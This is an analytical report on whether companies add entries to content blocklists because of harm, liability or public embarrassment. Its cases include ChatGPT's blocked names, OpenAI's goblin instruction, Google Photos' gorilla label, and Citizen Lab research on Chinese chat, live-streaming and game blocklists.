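# Do reactive topic blocklists in language models track harm or public embarrassment?

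## What a topic blocklist is, and how to tell harm from embarrassment

A topic blocklist is any set of words, names or subjects that a company makes a product refuse, whether the company stores the set as a list or trains an AI model to refuse it. Companies often extend their blocklists after something has gone wrong in public. This report asks whether those additions track harm to people or bad publicity for the company. In late 2024, for example, users found that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing the name David Mayer or any of five others, many of them names of people who had complained that the chatbot defamed them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the same names caused no error in OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models.

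A blocklist entry is a reactive addition if the company added it because of a particular incident, such as an event, a complaint or a news story. Companies seldom publish their refusal rules with a record of changes, so outsiders nearly always have to infer the cause from dates and the form of the rule.

### Where a block can sit

A chatbot has several parts, and a company can put a block in any of them. The crudest kind of block is a string filter, which blocks any text containing an exact sequence of characters. Because it ignores meaning, it blocks text about everyone who shares a blocked name but misses misspellings. It also gives outsiders the clearest evidence of a block, because it acts every time that exact string appears and only then.

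A moderation classifier is a separate model that scores text for prohibited content and can block text that scores too high. Rewording a sentence may move its score across the blocking threshold, so an outsider has to try many phrasings to find that threshold. OpenAI offers its classifier to developers as a separate service, so Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, could submit passages to it directly instead of going through a chatbot.

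The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's conversation. It is written in ordinary prose, and the company can change it without retraining the model. Users do not normally see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says that even developers who build on those models may not know that OpenAI's own system messages exist or what they contain. Outsiders can read a system prompt only if it leaks or the company publishes it.

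A trained refusal is one the language model has learned to give, so there is no list to inspect. The model may answer a question on one try and refuse it on the next. Finally, there are product rules, such as an age limit or the withdrawal of a feature. Everyone can see these rules, but seldom the reason for them.

OpenAI used several of these layers at once against a verbal habit. Its models had begun using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added a line to the prompt for Codex, its coding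 tool. The line, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception where a creature was clearly relevant. Anyone could read the exact rule in a file on their own computer, but outsiders would have found almost no trace of the data filtering if OpenAI had not described it.

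Codex's file is a client-side list, which means it sits in the user's app or the app downloads it. Outsiders can extract an entire client-side list and compare its versions. A server-side list stays on the company's machines, and outsiders can only sample it by testing. Most blocks in AI chatbots are server-side, which makes the form of a refusal worth studying.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and sorted the refusals into three types. In an error refusal, the application returns an error instead of an answer. A canned refusal is a preset text, which the researchers detected by counting identical replies to different questions. They used a second model to identify the remaining refusals, which they classed as generated. They attribute errors and canned texts to filters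 outside the model, and generated refusals to its training. This is a reasonable assumption, but it can be wrong, since some of the generated refusals came from models that did not know who the person was. The researchers add that outsiders often cannot establish whether a refusal was deliberate.

### Three possible drivers

Harm means injury to someone outside the company that would occur whether or not anyone reported it. A person who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice falls ill even if no journalist hears of it. Embarrassment is the damage to a company from being publicly linked to an output or message. It includes damage to a government that the company answers to. This matters for the Chinese messaging apps whose blocklists researchers were extracting well before ChatGPT existed. Liability is the risk of a lawsuit, a fine or an official order.

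OpenAI's own document partly makes this distinction by listing preventing "serious harm to users or others" and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as separate goals. The second goal combines two risks that can occur separately, since a company can receive a legal threat that never becomes public or be ridiculed without being sued. Commentators on the blocked names differed over which of these risks the blocks addressed. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interpreted the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats, while Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, wrote of filters that keep the company out of both embarrassment and legal trouble.

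Harm, legal risk and embarrassment often occur together. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real man injures him, gives him grounds to sue and makes a good headline. People within a company may also want the same rule for different reasons. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from safety, legal and communications all weigh in on the same text. So a rule may have no single motive. It is easier to examine what the rule covers, where it applies and how long it lasts. These features can fit one motive better than another, even when nobody outside the company knows why the rule was adopted.

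### Trigger and target

A rule's trigger is whatever drew the company's attention, and its target is what the rule prevents. People who argue that blocklists are public relations tend to confuse the two, and an old case from image recognition shows why that is misleading.

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné tweeted that Google Photos, an app that labels pictures automatically, had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. The tweet "embarrassed Google", according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), and the company apologised. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that Google then stopped the app from returning the label, even for pictures of gorillas. Publicity prompted the block, but the block also stopped an insult that users would have kept receiving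 without the tweet.

Publicity is also one of the main ways a company learns about harm. In its account of how it revises its rules, OpenAI puts public issues and feedback first among the recurring inputs, ahead of problems its own staff notice in testing. If a company learned of a harm from a news story, it would act the next day whether it cared only about the harm or only about its reputation. The timing of its response therefore does very little to show which motive it had.

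Even if a rule prevents harm, the company may have adopted it to avoid embarrassment, because harmful outputs are usually the ones that make the worst headlines.

### Public shocks

Research on online platforms such as social media described this sequence before chatbots were common. In *Public Platforms* (2016), Ananny and Gillespie call an incident a "public shock" when it provokes widely visible criticism that challenges the basic way a platform works and presses its owners to behave differently. The owners often respond with an exception, a narrow departure from their usual practice that leaves the underlying business unchanged.

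Their main case is the ride-hailing company Uber. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's pricing algorithm reportedly more than doubled many fares. Users complained, the press covered the complaints, and Uber halted the increases. In 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its prices in emergencies, and extended the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and fares there rose to as much as four times the usual price until another public outcry led Uber to reverse the increases.

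Uber's cap applied only in the country whose officials had investigated the company, though a passenger fleeing danger in Australia would be harmed just as much. The rule may have followed the scandal rather than the harm, but liability explains the gap about as well as embarrassment does.

Ananny and Gillespie also point out that the exceptions the public hears about are only the visible part of constant adjustments. If a company adds a rule after an unpublicized internal finding, outsiders will probably never learn of it. The documented cases are therefore a skewed sample and will make blocklists look more responsive to publicity than they are.

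### Five tests

A comparison in which harm and embarrassment lead to different rules would show which one drives a blocklist. Outsiders can usually get enough evidence to make five such comparisons.

| Test | If harm drives the rule | If embarrassment drives it | Where liability differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet harm: did the company leave alone an equal harm that got no publicity? | No, once it knew | Yes | A private legal threat is enough to prompt a rule |
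| Mockery: did it block output that was harmless but widely mocked? | No | Yes | No, unless someone could sue over it |
| Variants: does the rule cover equally harmful variants? | Yes, as far as the company can identify them | Only the words in the story, and those a journalist would try next | It covers the person who complained and omits others in the same position |
| Reach: does the rule apply wherever the harm could occur? | Yes | Mainly in the product that the public sees | It follows jurisdictions and contracts |
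| Persistence: does the company drop the rule when attention fades? | No, it stays until the danger passes or a better fix arrives | Yes, or it stays because removing it is a risk | It lasts as long as the claim, settlement or law |

The quiet-harm test is the most direct and the hardest to run. It requires two harms of similar gravity, one reported in the press and one not, and evidence that the company knew of both. Without that evidence, the company may have failed to act on the unreported harm only because it didn't know about it. The best evidence would be a dated private report that led to no action, followed by a news story about the same problem and a new rule soon after.

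The goblin case shows that the mockery test can mislead. OpenAI suppressed harmless mentions of goblins that people laughed at, but the order of events does not suggest that embarrassment was the reason. Users had complained in late 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal tics. The check included "goblin" because a safety researcher had run into a few and asked for it, and it found that use of the word had risen by 175%. Months later, employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the creatures again, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The press coverage came after the release, when people discovered that instruction. Wanting to make the product less irritating is enough to explain what OpenAI did. Mockery is evidence that a company acted out of embarrassment only if it came before the suppression and the output was not a defect the company would have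 fixed anyway.

A rule can under-block, leaving equally harmful variants of the blocked material available, or over-block, refusing harmless material because it resembles what the rule was meant to stop. Google Photos did both. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Wired ran 40,000 images through the app and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", though the app still found baboons, gibbons and marmosets. "Baboon" is no less harmful a label for a Black man than "gorilla". Adding it to the list would have taken Google almost no effort, so the omission is some evidence against the harm account, unless the engineers knew that their software never confused people with baboons. The underlying fault also caused other errors. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google's image labelling had tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun". Where covering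 the variants is expensive or technically impossible, a narrow rule is weak evidence either way, because a company worried only about harm would also start with the worst case.

The obvious pattern to look for in a rule's reach is a block that applies in ChatGPT but not in the API, as with the names that only ChatGPT refused to write. This difference can be innocent, since OpenAI allows rules to vary by product and by the user's age, and a public chatbot has users that an API mostly lacks. But OpenAI also lists a few critical harms, including weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, that its models must never facilitate in any deployment. When it confines a rule to the consumer app, it is not treating the matter as one of those harms. Liability may also explain the difference, if a contract makes developers responsible for what their applications produce.

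Ananny and Gillespie observe that outcries subside quickly and that companies can then quietly undo the exceptions they made. A rule that disappears this way while the danger remains points to embarrassment, but a rule that stays could reflect either motive. Eight years after Alciné's tweet, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in Google Photos. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys or orangutans. It no longer found baboons either, so Google may have widened the block in the meantime. Computer vision had improved greatly by then, but The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) explains that the companies still feared repeating the mistake. That fear could be for the people mislabelled or for the company's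 reputation. Either way, keeping the block had little downside for Google, while lifting it risked another incident like the one in 2015.

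## TOM-Skype and Sina UC, 2011 to 2013

Researchers could read the full blocklists of two Chinese chat apps, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, and did so every day, whereas outsiders could only guess at Google's blocked labels by searching for one animal after another. TOM-Skype was the Chinese edition of Skype, run by a joint venture between Skype and the Chinese company TOM Online. Sina UC belonged to Sina, which also owns the microblogging site Weibo. Both apps checked messages against lists stored on the user's device. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2013) tracked these lists for up to 21 months and compared the changes with the news.

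Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users write. It forbids broad categories of content, such as spreading rumours or harming the honour of the nation, and leaves company staff to work out which words those categories cover. A company that misses something the authorities care about risks a penalty, though the embarrassment would fall mostly on the government.

### Getting hold of the lists

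Knockel, Crandall and Saia first decrypted TOM-Skype's lists in 2011 and described the work in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*. They watched the app's network traffic to find the web addresses it fetched its lists from. The files were encrypted, so the researchers redirected the app to their own server, which let them send it any file. They knew from earlier work that TOM-Skype blocked the word "fuck". They deleted half of the encrypted list at a time and checked whether the app still blocked the word, until they found the line that contained it. Then they altered that line and watched what the app blocked instead.

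This was enough to work out the simple cipher. Decrypting each byte means flipping a fixed pattern of its bits, then subtracting the encrypted byte before it. Newer versions of TOM-Skype used stronger encryption and resisted debuggers, the tools programmers use to inspect a running program. The researchers got round this by making the app run their own code, which let them isolate the part that decrypted the list. Sina UC had no such defences.

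Once the researchers had the addresses and keys, they could download every list daily. They began with TOM-Skype on 24 April 2011, added Sina UC that August, and stopped on 31 January 2013. The downloads gave them every entry, including ones nobody would have guessed, and showed to within a day when each was added or removed.

### Who wrote them

The 88 lists contained 4,256 different keywords, and only 138 of these, or 3.2%, appeared in both apps. The percentage is low partly because it is a share of all the keywords combined. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that worked on the study, counted 2,574 keywords for TOM-Skype and 1,818 for Sina UC, so the shared words made up about 5% of TOM-Skype's keywords and 8% of Sina UC's. That is still very little for two companies under the same laws. *Whiskey, Weed, and Wukan on the World Wide Web*, by Aase, Crandall and colleagues,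 reports an even smaller overlap for a single day, 6 April 2012, with 21 words in common between a TOM-Skype list of 1,130 and a Sina UC list of 1,490. All 21 were words one would expect on any Chinese list, such as "falun", from the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

If a ministry had sent both companies a master list, their blocklists would have had far more entries in common. Crandall and colleagues conclude that the authorities probably gave general guidance and left the wording to the companies. Aase and colleagues use the term "intern effect" because parts of the lists looked like the work of an overworked student told vaguely to filter anything that might be illegal. Other entries gave exact places and times of protests, which an intern would be unlikely to come up with alone.

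The government may well have supplied some of the keywords. Ng (2013) searched Weibo for every keyword from the two apps. TOM-Skype's list included an eight-character slogan calling for an end to officials' privileges, and Weibo blocked it too, but only if the user typed it exactly. The phrase had eight results on Google, so it is hard to believe that two companies picked it independently, although both could have been scanning the same dissident newspaper. Ng also points out that Sina UC's list lacked the slogan, which is odd if the government was distributing it. On paper, microblog companies also had to give security agencies access that let officers enter blocked keywords themselves, according to *Challenged in China*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists.

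The evidence fits company staff writing most of the entries and officials supplying a few. If so, most entries are a company's guesses about what the authorities would object to, and they could easily include things the government had never asked for.

The lists also changed a great deal. Crandall and colleagues compared the first and last versions of eleven lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common. Nine of the eleven scored 0.09 or lower. The exceptions were Sina UC's list of forbidden usernames, at 0.76, and a TOM-Skype list that consisted of the same single word in both versions.

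These scores exaggerate the turnover because several lists ended with only one keyword, and a nearly emptied list scores close to zero regardless of earlier changes. The lists for older versions of TOM-Skype are better evidence because they still held hundreds of keywords at the end. They scored 0.03 and 0.09, so TOM Online had replaced most of their contents.

### What happened on 21 March 2012

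The table gives the main events that the researchers matched to TOM-Skype's lists. Sina UC hardly reacted to the news at all.

| Event | Date | Keywords added to TOM-Skype | Date of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for "Jasmine" pro-democracy rallies | from 20 February 2011 | 132 in total | many before tracking began |
| Wenzhou train crash | 23 July 2011 | 9 | 21 March 2012 |
| Self-immolation of Jamyang Palden, a Tibetan monk | 14 March 2012 | 9 | 21 March 2012 |
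| Dismissal of Bo Xilai, party chief of Chongqing | 15 March 2012 | 50 | 21 March 2012 |
| Fatal Ferrari crash in Beijing | 18 March 2012 | 24 | 21 March 2012 |
| Japan's purchase of disputed islands | 11 September 2012 | 11 | 20 September 2012 |
| Reported arrests of Church of Almighty God members | 19 December 2012 | 4, then 4 more | 19 and 20 December 2012 |

Crandall and colleagues date Bo's dismissal to 16 March in one place and 18 March in another, but Caixin's *Bo Xilai Removed From Chongqing Post* (2012) reported it on 15 March. They also once date the 50 Bo keywords to 21 March 2013, which is after they had stopped collecting data and two days after they submitted the paper. The year must be a misprint for 2012.

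TOM-Skype added terms for four of the seven events on the same day, 21 March 2012. The delays ranged from three days for the Ferrari crash to eight months for the train. Aase and colleagues report that TOM-Skype's updates were infrequent and sometimes months apart, so the simplest explanation is that someone entered everything that seemed sensitive at the time in one update. The three-day delay would then show only that the Ferrari crash happened three days before that update.

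An earlier batch supports this reading. On 16 May 2011 TOM Online added "self-immolation", "anti-Japan" and Bo Xilai's name to a TOM-Skype list, and it removed all three the next day. Crandall and colleagues mention that the same list grew to 1,421 keywords for one day that month, then fell back to 399. The three keywords were almost certainly part of that larger upload, which may have been a mistake. Anyone who saw only "self-immolation" might have taken it for a response to a Tibetan monk's death two months earlier.

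What the company chose to put in the batch is more informative than the date.

### The train crash and the promotion

Two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, killing 40 people. Many people accused the authorities of burying carriages to hide evidence, and within days officials told the media to limit their coverage. TOM-Skype added nothing about the crash to its lists, although it was still adding other words. Aase and colleagues found that entries such as "Occupy Shanghai" and "Occupy Wenzhou" appeared soon after the Occupy Wall Street protests began in New York that September.

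Zhang Dejiang, the vice premier in charge of transport, had drawn criticism for his handling of the rescue. On 15 March 2012 he replaced Bo as party chief of Chongqing, as the BBC's *Bo Xilai removed by China from Chongqing leader post* reported. Six days later TOM Online added nine terms about the crash to the list, all concerning Zhang's part in it, such as "Dejiang buried train crash". It also added "Dejiang SARS", a reference to the 2003 epidemic in the province he then ran, and a phrase about an old corruption case at a newspaper.

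Crandall and colleagues suggest that the crash may have become more politically salient when Zhang was promoted. The other additions make this persuasive. The nine-year-old epidemic was no more dangerous in March 2012 than before, but Zhang, whose record included it, had just taken over the post at the centre of China's biggest political scandal in years. Many of the lists had included his full name since before the crash, so the new entries for his name mainly caught people who shortened it. On the quiet-harm test, the crash is the dataset's clearest evidence of embarrassment, because a disaster that killed 40 people led to no new keywords until it could embarrass a newly prominent official.

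The Bo entries fit the same account less well. The scandal had been public since early February, when Bo's former police chief fled to a US consulate, and the 50 keywords came only after Bo fell. But he was already disgraced by then, so the keywords cannot have been meant to protect his reputation. They may have been meant to protect the party's, and the scandal also threatened a change of leadership planned for that autumn. Nine more terms followed on 29 March. Some called on people to gather in Chongqing to support Bo, and one gave the date as 17 March, which had already passed. That entry could still catch people discussing the gathering, but it came too late to stop anyone from going.

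Ling Gu, the driver who died in the Ferrari, was the son of Ling Jihua, a close ally of President Hu Jintao. Two women in the car were injured but survived. Talking about the accident endangered nobody, but a senior official's son in a sports car was the kind of story that made people angry about corruption. Still, none of the 24 new keywords named the father or the son. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing car crash opens door to another scandal in China* (2012), the driver's identity was only a rumour at the time. Yet Weibo and two search engines had reportedly blocked "Master Ling" within a day, so the rumour had reached people at other companies. Perhaps whoever updated TOM-Skype's list had not heard it.

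Blocking this story may have made the embarrassment worse. The China Media Project (2012) reported that a Beijing newspaper's post about the crash had disappeared from Weibo by eight the next morning. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2012) reported that the censorship led people to speculate about who had been in the car.

### Deaths and demonstrations

Between March 2011 and 21 March 2012, 29 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest against Chinese policy. Until 21 March, TOM-Skype's lists had no keywords about these self-immolations apart from the one-day entry in May 2011. That day, TOM Online added nine terms about one man, Jamyang Palden, and the protests that followed his self-immolation. Seventy more Tibetans set themselves on fire before the researchers stopped tracking the lists. TOM Online added no keywords about them, although it updated its lists in September and December.

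Restricting talk of self-immolation could reasonably be justified as preventing harm, since publicity may lead others to imitate it. A list written to prevent imitation would have kept the general term and covered the later deaths, but TOM-Skype's list did neither.

It did include "students demonstrations" and "Qinghai, student". About 4,000 students protested over language rights in three counties of Qinghai province on the day Palden set himself on fire, and more large demonstrations followed. The anniversaries of a Tibetan uprising and of riots in Lhasa also made the month tense. Crandall and colleagues think these protests may have led the authorities to send companies specific instructions. If so, they find it surprising that similar protests later in the year brought no additions.

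The Jasmine entries were also aimed at gatherings. In February 2011, after the uprisings in the Arab world, anonymous calls for rallies in Chinese cities began circulating. TOM-Skype's lists included the street corners where people were to meet and phrases from the instructions, such as "Hold a microphone to indicate liberty". When Knockel and colleagues searched Google for that exact phrase in July 2011, they got nine results, so whoever added it to the list had closely read an obscure document.

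A government that fears a crowd wants to stop people from meeting, whether or not the meeting would embarrass it, so neither harm nor embarrassment describes this motive well. Crandall and colleagues cite a study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which compared censored and uncensored posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites and found that censors concentrated on content that could mobilise people. TOM Online's own motive would still have been liability, because it had to satisfy the government. But outsiders who sort these entries into harm or embarrassment will put some in a category that doesn't fit.

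The anti-Japanese protests of September 2012 come closest to a real case of harm. Japan's government bought three islands that China also claims, and protests, some of them violent, broke out in more than 80 Chinese cities. On 15 September officials told websites to remove material that encouraged demonstrations, rioting or looting. Five days later TOM Online added words such as "molotov cocktail", but also "banner" and "slogan", which suggests that it was worried about peaceful protest too. The additions never worked because TOM Online had encrypted them with an outdated method that the current app could not read. It added them again the next day with the same mistake and never fixed it. Sina UC removed "anti-Japan" and several related words from its lists two days after the official order. Crandall and colleagues could think of no sensible purpose for this and suspect an error.

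The only clear same-day reaction followed news of the arrests of Church of Almighty God members. State media reported on 19 December 2012 that police had arrested 500 people linked to the group and accused them of spreading rumours that the world would end on 21 December. Four keywords appeared that day and four the next. One of them, "red dragon gospel", used the group's name for the Communist Party. No other known event shares these dates, so the additions look like a response to the arrests. Panic about the end of the world might count as a harm, but a nickname for the ruling party has little to do with that panic.

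Some important events led to no new keywords. None were added for Hong Kong's elections in September 2012 or for the large protests there that month over a new school curriculum. TOM-Skype had four terms from May 2011 about the November 2012 party congress, which chose China's new leaders, but added none as the congress approached. Crandall and colleagues also count the censorship of a newspaper, *Southern Weekly*, in January 2013 as an event the lists missed. This is weaker evidence, since TOM-Skype's last observed update was the month before and the company may have stopped maintaining the lists.

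The researchers selected events from the news and looked for matching keywords, a method that favours political topics. The two largest categories in the dataset were illicit goods and services, with 677 keywords, and sexual content, with 663. Many of the illicit goods and services keywords concerned drugs and weapons, where preventing harm is an obvious possible reason for blocking. New drug slang has no dated headline to match, so this method would not have shown whether TOM Online was adding such words promptly.

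### Spellings, products and how long a block lasts

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so users got past the filters with homophones and other variants of blocked terms, which the people who maintained the lists then added. The entries for Bo Xilai included homophones of his name, a version with a circle in place of one character, the English coinage "bullshitliar", and a riddle on "Bo", which can mean "thin". The lists also contained "jasmine revolution" written backwards, and "32x2", "VI IV" and "May 35th" for the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, which Chinese people often call "six-four".

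Knockel and colleagues conjectured that such coinages work until the censors hear of them, which happens often. Because these were string filters, someone had to notice or anticipate each evasion to add it to the list. The lists do well on the variants test if only spelling is considered. But TOM Online could block several disguised forms of one politician's name and still have no entries for the next 70 Tibetans who did what Palden had done. Thorough coverage of one incident is therefore weak evidence that a rule covers similar incidents.

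Sina is a useful comparison for the reach of these rules because it owned both a private chat app, Sina UC, and a public microblog, Weibo. Weibo blocked searches about the Ferrari, the islands and the party congress as the news broke. Aase and colleagues found that Sina UC's lists did not follow current events and seemed aimed more at spam than at politics, though they included many political words. When Ng tested keywords from TOM-Skype and Sina UC on Weibo in June 2013, Sina UC's were 77% more likely to be blocked than other words on the combined list. Blocking on Sina's two products therefore overlapped somewhat, but Weibo still allowed most of Sina UC's keywords.

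A company that cared mainly about visible embarrassment would behave this way, concentrating on the product where a post can reach millions. A company that was following the rules would do the same. Aase and colleagues cite a report that different government bodies supervised news and private communications. Sina UC also had only about 1% of the chat market, so Sina may not have thought it worth much effort.

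Weibo also gives better evidence than the chat apps on how long blocks last. In December 2011, residents of Wukan protested after a man died in police custody. Aase and colleagues saw the village's name almost vanish from Weibo posts as police surrounded Wukan, then return a week later when the government and the villagers announced an agreement. They infer that the block, if there was one, lasted until the story became good news for the government. Ng found that 54 terms became searchable between 6 and 29 June 2013. At least 29 of them referred to the Tiananmen killings, whose anniversary had just passed. Another was "Ferrari death", which Weibo was still blocking more than a year after the crash.

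TOM-Skype's old entries are harder to interpret. The nine Tibetan terms stayed on its lists until the end of the study, but the lists were so badly kept that this may only mean nobody deleted them.

### From blocking to silent surveillance

As well as blocking messages, most versions of TOM-Skype sent the company's servers a copy of any message that contained a keyword, usually with the sender's name and the time. *Breaching Trust*, a 2008 investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, had already found millions of such records on servers that anyone could access.

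Newer versions had a separate list used only for surveillance. A message containing one of its keywords went through normally, and neither user could tell that the app had reported it. During 2011, TOM Online cut the blocking lists for these versions to a single keyword but kept updating the surveillance lists. The keyword left on one blocking list was Rong Shoujing, the pseudonym of a writer who had alleged that police tortured the artist Ai Weiwei. For one day in March 2012, that list contained his name 1,134 times.

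A surveillance list copies messages without blocking them, so it is not strictly a blocklist. All 24 Ferrari keywords went onto one, so people using a recent version of TOM-Skype could discuss the crash without noticing any restriction. The change also explains why the surveillance list for one version included terms as broad as "Internet" and "Chinese person". Blocking every message with those words would have made the app almost useless, but users wouldn't notice if it only copied the messages.

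It is uncertain why the company switched from blocking to surveillance. Crandall and colleagues connect the switch with the Jasmine rallies, because 69 rally keywords were removed from one blocking list on 25 April 2011 and 75 were added to a surveillance list on 16 May. But 16 May was the day of the mass upload, which weakens the connection. Knockel and colleagues suggested that the April changes may have been made because China and the United States were about to hold talks on human rights. Blocking is visible to the people it affects and surveillance is not, so the switch would have helped both the government and Skype avoid some awkward questions. Skype had reason to avoid them, because TOM-Skype's filtering and storage of messages had brought it "significant negative media attention", as it told American regulators in 2011.

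The researchers could see all this only because of how these two apps were built, and neither app was typical. TOM-Skype had about 2.1 million daily users, while the market leader, QQ, had 190 million and kept its lists on its own servers. In April 2012 the researchers sent TOM-Skype's surveillance keywords through QQ, which filtered nine of them. When they repeated the test in February 2013, QQ filtered none. It may have relaxed its rules or begun to monitor messages without blocking them, and outside testing cannot show which.

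Microsoft, which had bought Skype in 2011, ended the partnership with TOM in November 2013. The University of New Mexico researchers found no censorship or surveillance built into the version that replaced TOM-Skype, but warned that Microsoft could still censor or monitor messages as they passed through its servers.

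## YY, WeChat and Chinese mobile games, 2015 to 2020

In February 2015 some of the researchers who had tracked TOM-Skype and Sina UC began downloading the blocklists of Chinese live-streaming apps. People often used these apps to broadcast karaoke, and viewers bought the singers virtual gifts such as roses. YY, the largest, had about 117 million monthly users. The app kept its blocklist on the user's device and downloaded a new copy every time it started, so the researchers could check for changes every hour. By October 2016 they had collected 19,464 different keywords from YY and two smaller apps, 9158 and Sina Show, according to *What Lies Beneath China’s Live-Streaming Apps?*, by Citizen Lab director Deibert.

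### Scams, hymns and competitors

*Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, by Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, describes three lists in YY. The longest had 13,242 keywords, and YY silently dropped any message that contained one. YY replaced the 20 words on another list with asterisks. The third list, called Finance, contained phrases from phishing scams. YY delivered messages containing these phrases but warned the recipient to check who had really sent them.

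Between February and mid-May 2015, YY updated its longest list 21 times, mainly in response to online scams. These additions fit the harm account well, and the TOM-Skype study would have missed most of them because it was based on news events. YY also had a business interest in blocking scams, since users who lose their savings to fraud stop buying the platform's virtual roses.

Other additions did follow the news. On 23 April 2015, while the authorities were demolishing churches, YY began replacing the titles of Chinese Christian songs with asterisks. It stopped a week later. The app 9158 added Zhou Yongkang's name to its blocklist about a month after prosecutors charged the former security chief with corruption. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016), which covers more than a year of changes to the three apps, concludes that their censorship was often a reaction to current events.

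Many of the keywords only mocked the government. They included "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname President Xi Jinping got after a publicised lunch at a bun shop, and a line from a poem about officials who cleaned up Beijing's air only when foreign leaders were visiting. Because nobody could organise a protest with a nickname, Knockel and colleagues dispute the view of King, Pan and Roberts that censors tolerate criticism unless it could mobilise people. Both findings could be right, because King's team studied which published posts disappeared from blogs and forums, while a blocklist contains terms that somebody expected to cause trouble.

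YY, 9158 and Sina Show also blocked references to competing apps. On 9 February 2015, for example, YY added "bobo.com", the address of another live-streaming service, to its blocklist. The apps probably wanted to keep their users and the money those users spent, since mentioning a competitor hurts no one, breaks no censorship rule and embarrasses neither the company nor the government. Any blocklist that a business controls can contain entries like this, and anyone who sorts entries only by harm, embarrassment and liability will misclassify them.

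YY also added keywords before an expected event. In the first five months of 2019 it added 306 keywords about the Tiananmen killings, whose thirtieth anniversary fell on 4 June. The dated examples in Citizen Lab's *Censored Commemoration* (2019) are all from the last four days of May. Nearly a third of the 306 concerned commemorations and activism in Hong Kong, including the names of car parks, although YY's users were mainly in mainland China. Some keywords were extremely broad, such as "thirtieth anniversary", which would also have blocked a message about a couple's thirtieth wedding anniversary.

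Additions like these are tied to known dates rather than new incidents, and they tend to stay on the list. Citizen Lab had found that platforms eventually lifted restrictions on the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo and on the 2017 party congress, but nearly every app it had studied since 2009 blocked words about Tiananmen. Those words made up 19% of YY's list.

### Where the words come from

The lack of overlap between TOM-Skype's and Sina UC's lists was evidence against a government master list, but it came from only two apps. Mobile games offered a much larger sample. They were also a good place to check whether officials dictate which words to block, because game companies in China have to submit their blocklists to regulators.

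Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) summarises work in which Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata extracted more than 180,000 keywords from over 200 games, which used them to filter players' chats and usernames. The researchers then tested what games with similar lists had in common. If city or provincial officials chose the words, companies based in the same place should have similar lists. If the rules depended on the type of game, lists should be similar within a genre, and if the rules changed over time, games approved around the same date should have similar lists. Location, genre and approval date did not consistently predict similarity, but a shared developer or publisher did.

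This is good evidence that companies assemble their own lists, but weaker evidence of how they choose the words. A publisher that reused one list in all its games would produce the same result whether its staff wrote the list, bought it or found it online.

Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018), in *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, looked for blocklists on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by searching for known sensitive words alongside terms such as "badword" and "filter". They downloaded 648,323 files and extracted 45,986 lists that contained Chinese text. A classifier trained on 27 known blocklists picked out 1,391 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 1,054 as blocklists, which together contained 215,007 different keywords. The most common keywords were sexual terms and references to Falun Gong.

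The median list had 1,026 keywords, which seems too many for one programmer to think up. Yet the lists overlapped very little, so they do not seem to have come from a common source either. The researchers do not resolve where the lists came from, but copying is part of the answer. Only 524 of the 1,054 lists were distinct, so about half the files repeated another file's list exactly, although some of these may have been copies of a whole project.

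It is also unclear why individual programmers included blocklists at all. They may have feared liability for themselves or for anyone who used their code, or thought of a filter as a normal part of software for the Chinese market. Some may have agreed with the censorship.

Copying between companies is easier to prove in particular cases. Jaccard similarity, the measure applied to TOM-Skype's lists, can miss copying when one list is much longer than the other. A list of 58 words copied whole into a list of 910 scores only 0.06. Knockel and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of each list appeared in the other and kept the higher figure, which in this example is 100%. This second measure exaggerates the similarity of short lists made up of common words, so researchers still have to read the lists to check a high score.

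One high score came from GuaGua, another live-streaming app, whose list did have 58 keywords. It was a list built into Sina UC in about 2004, with one word added. GuaGua's founders had worked on the software that became Sina UC, and their new company was still using the old list eleven years later. GuaGua had no way of downloading updates to it.

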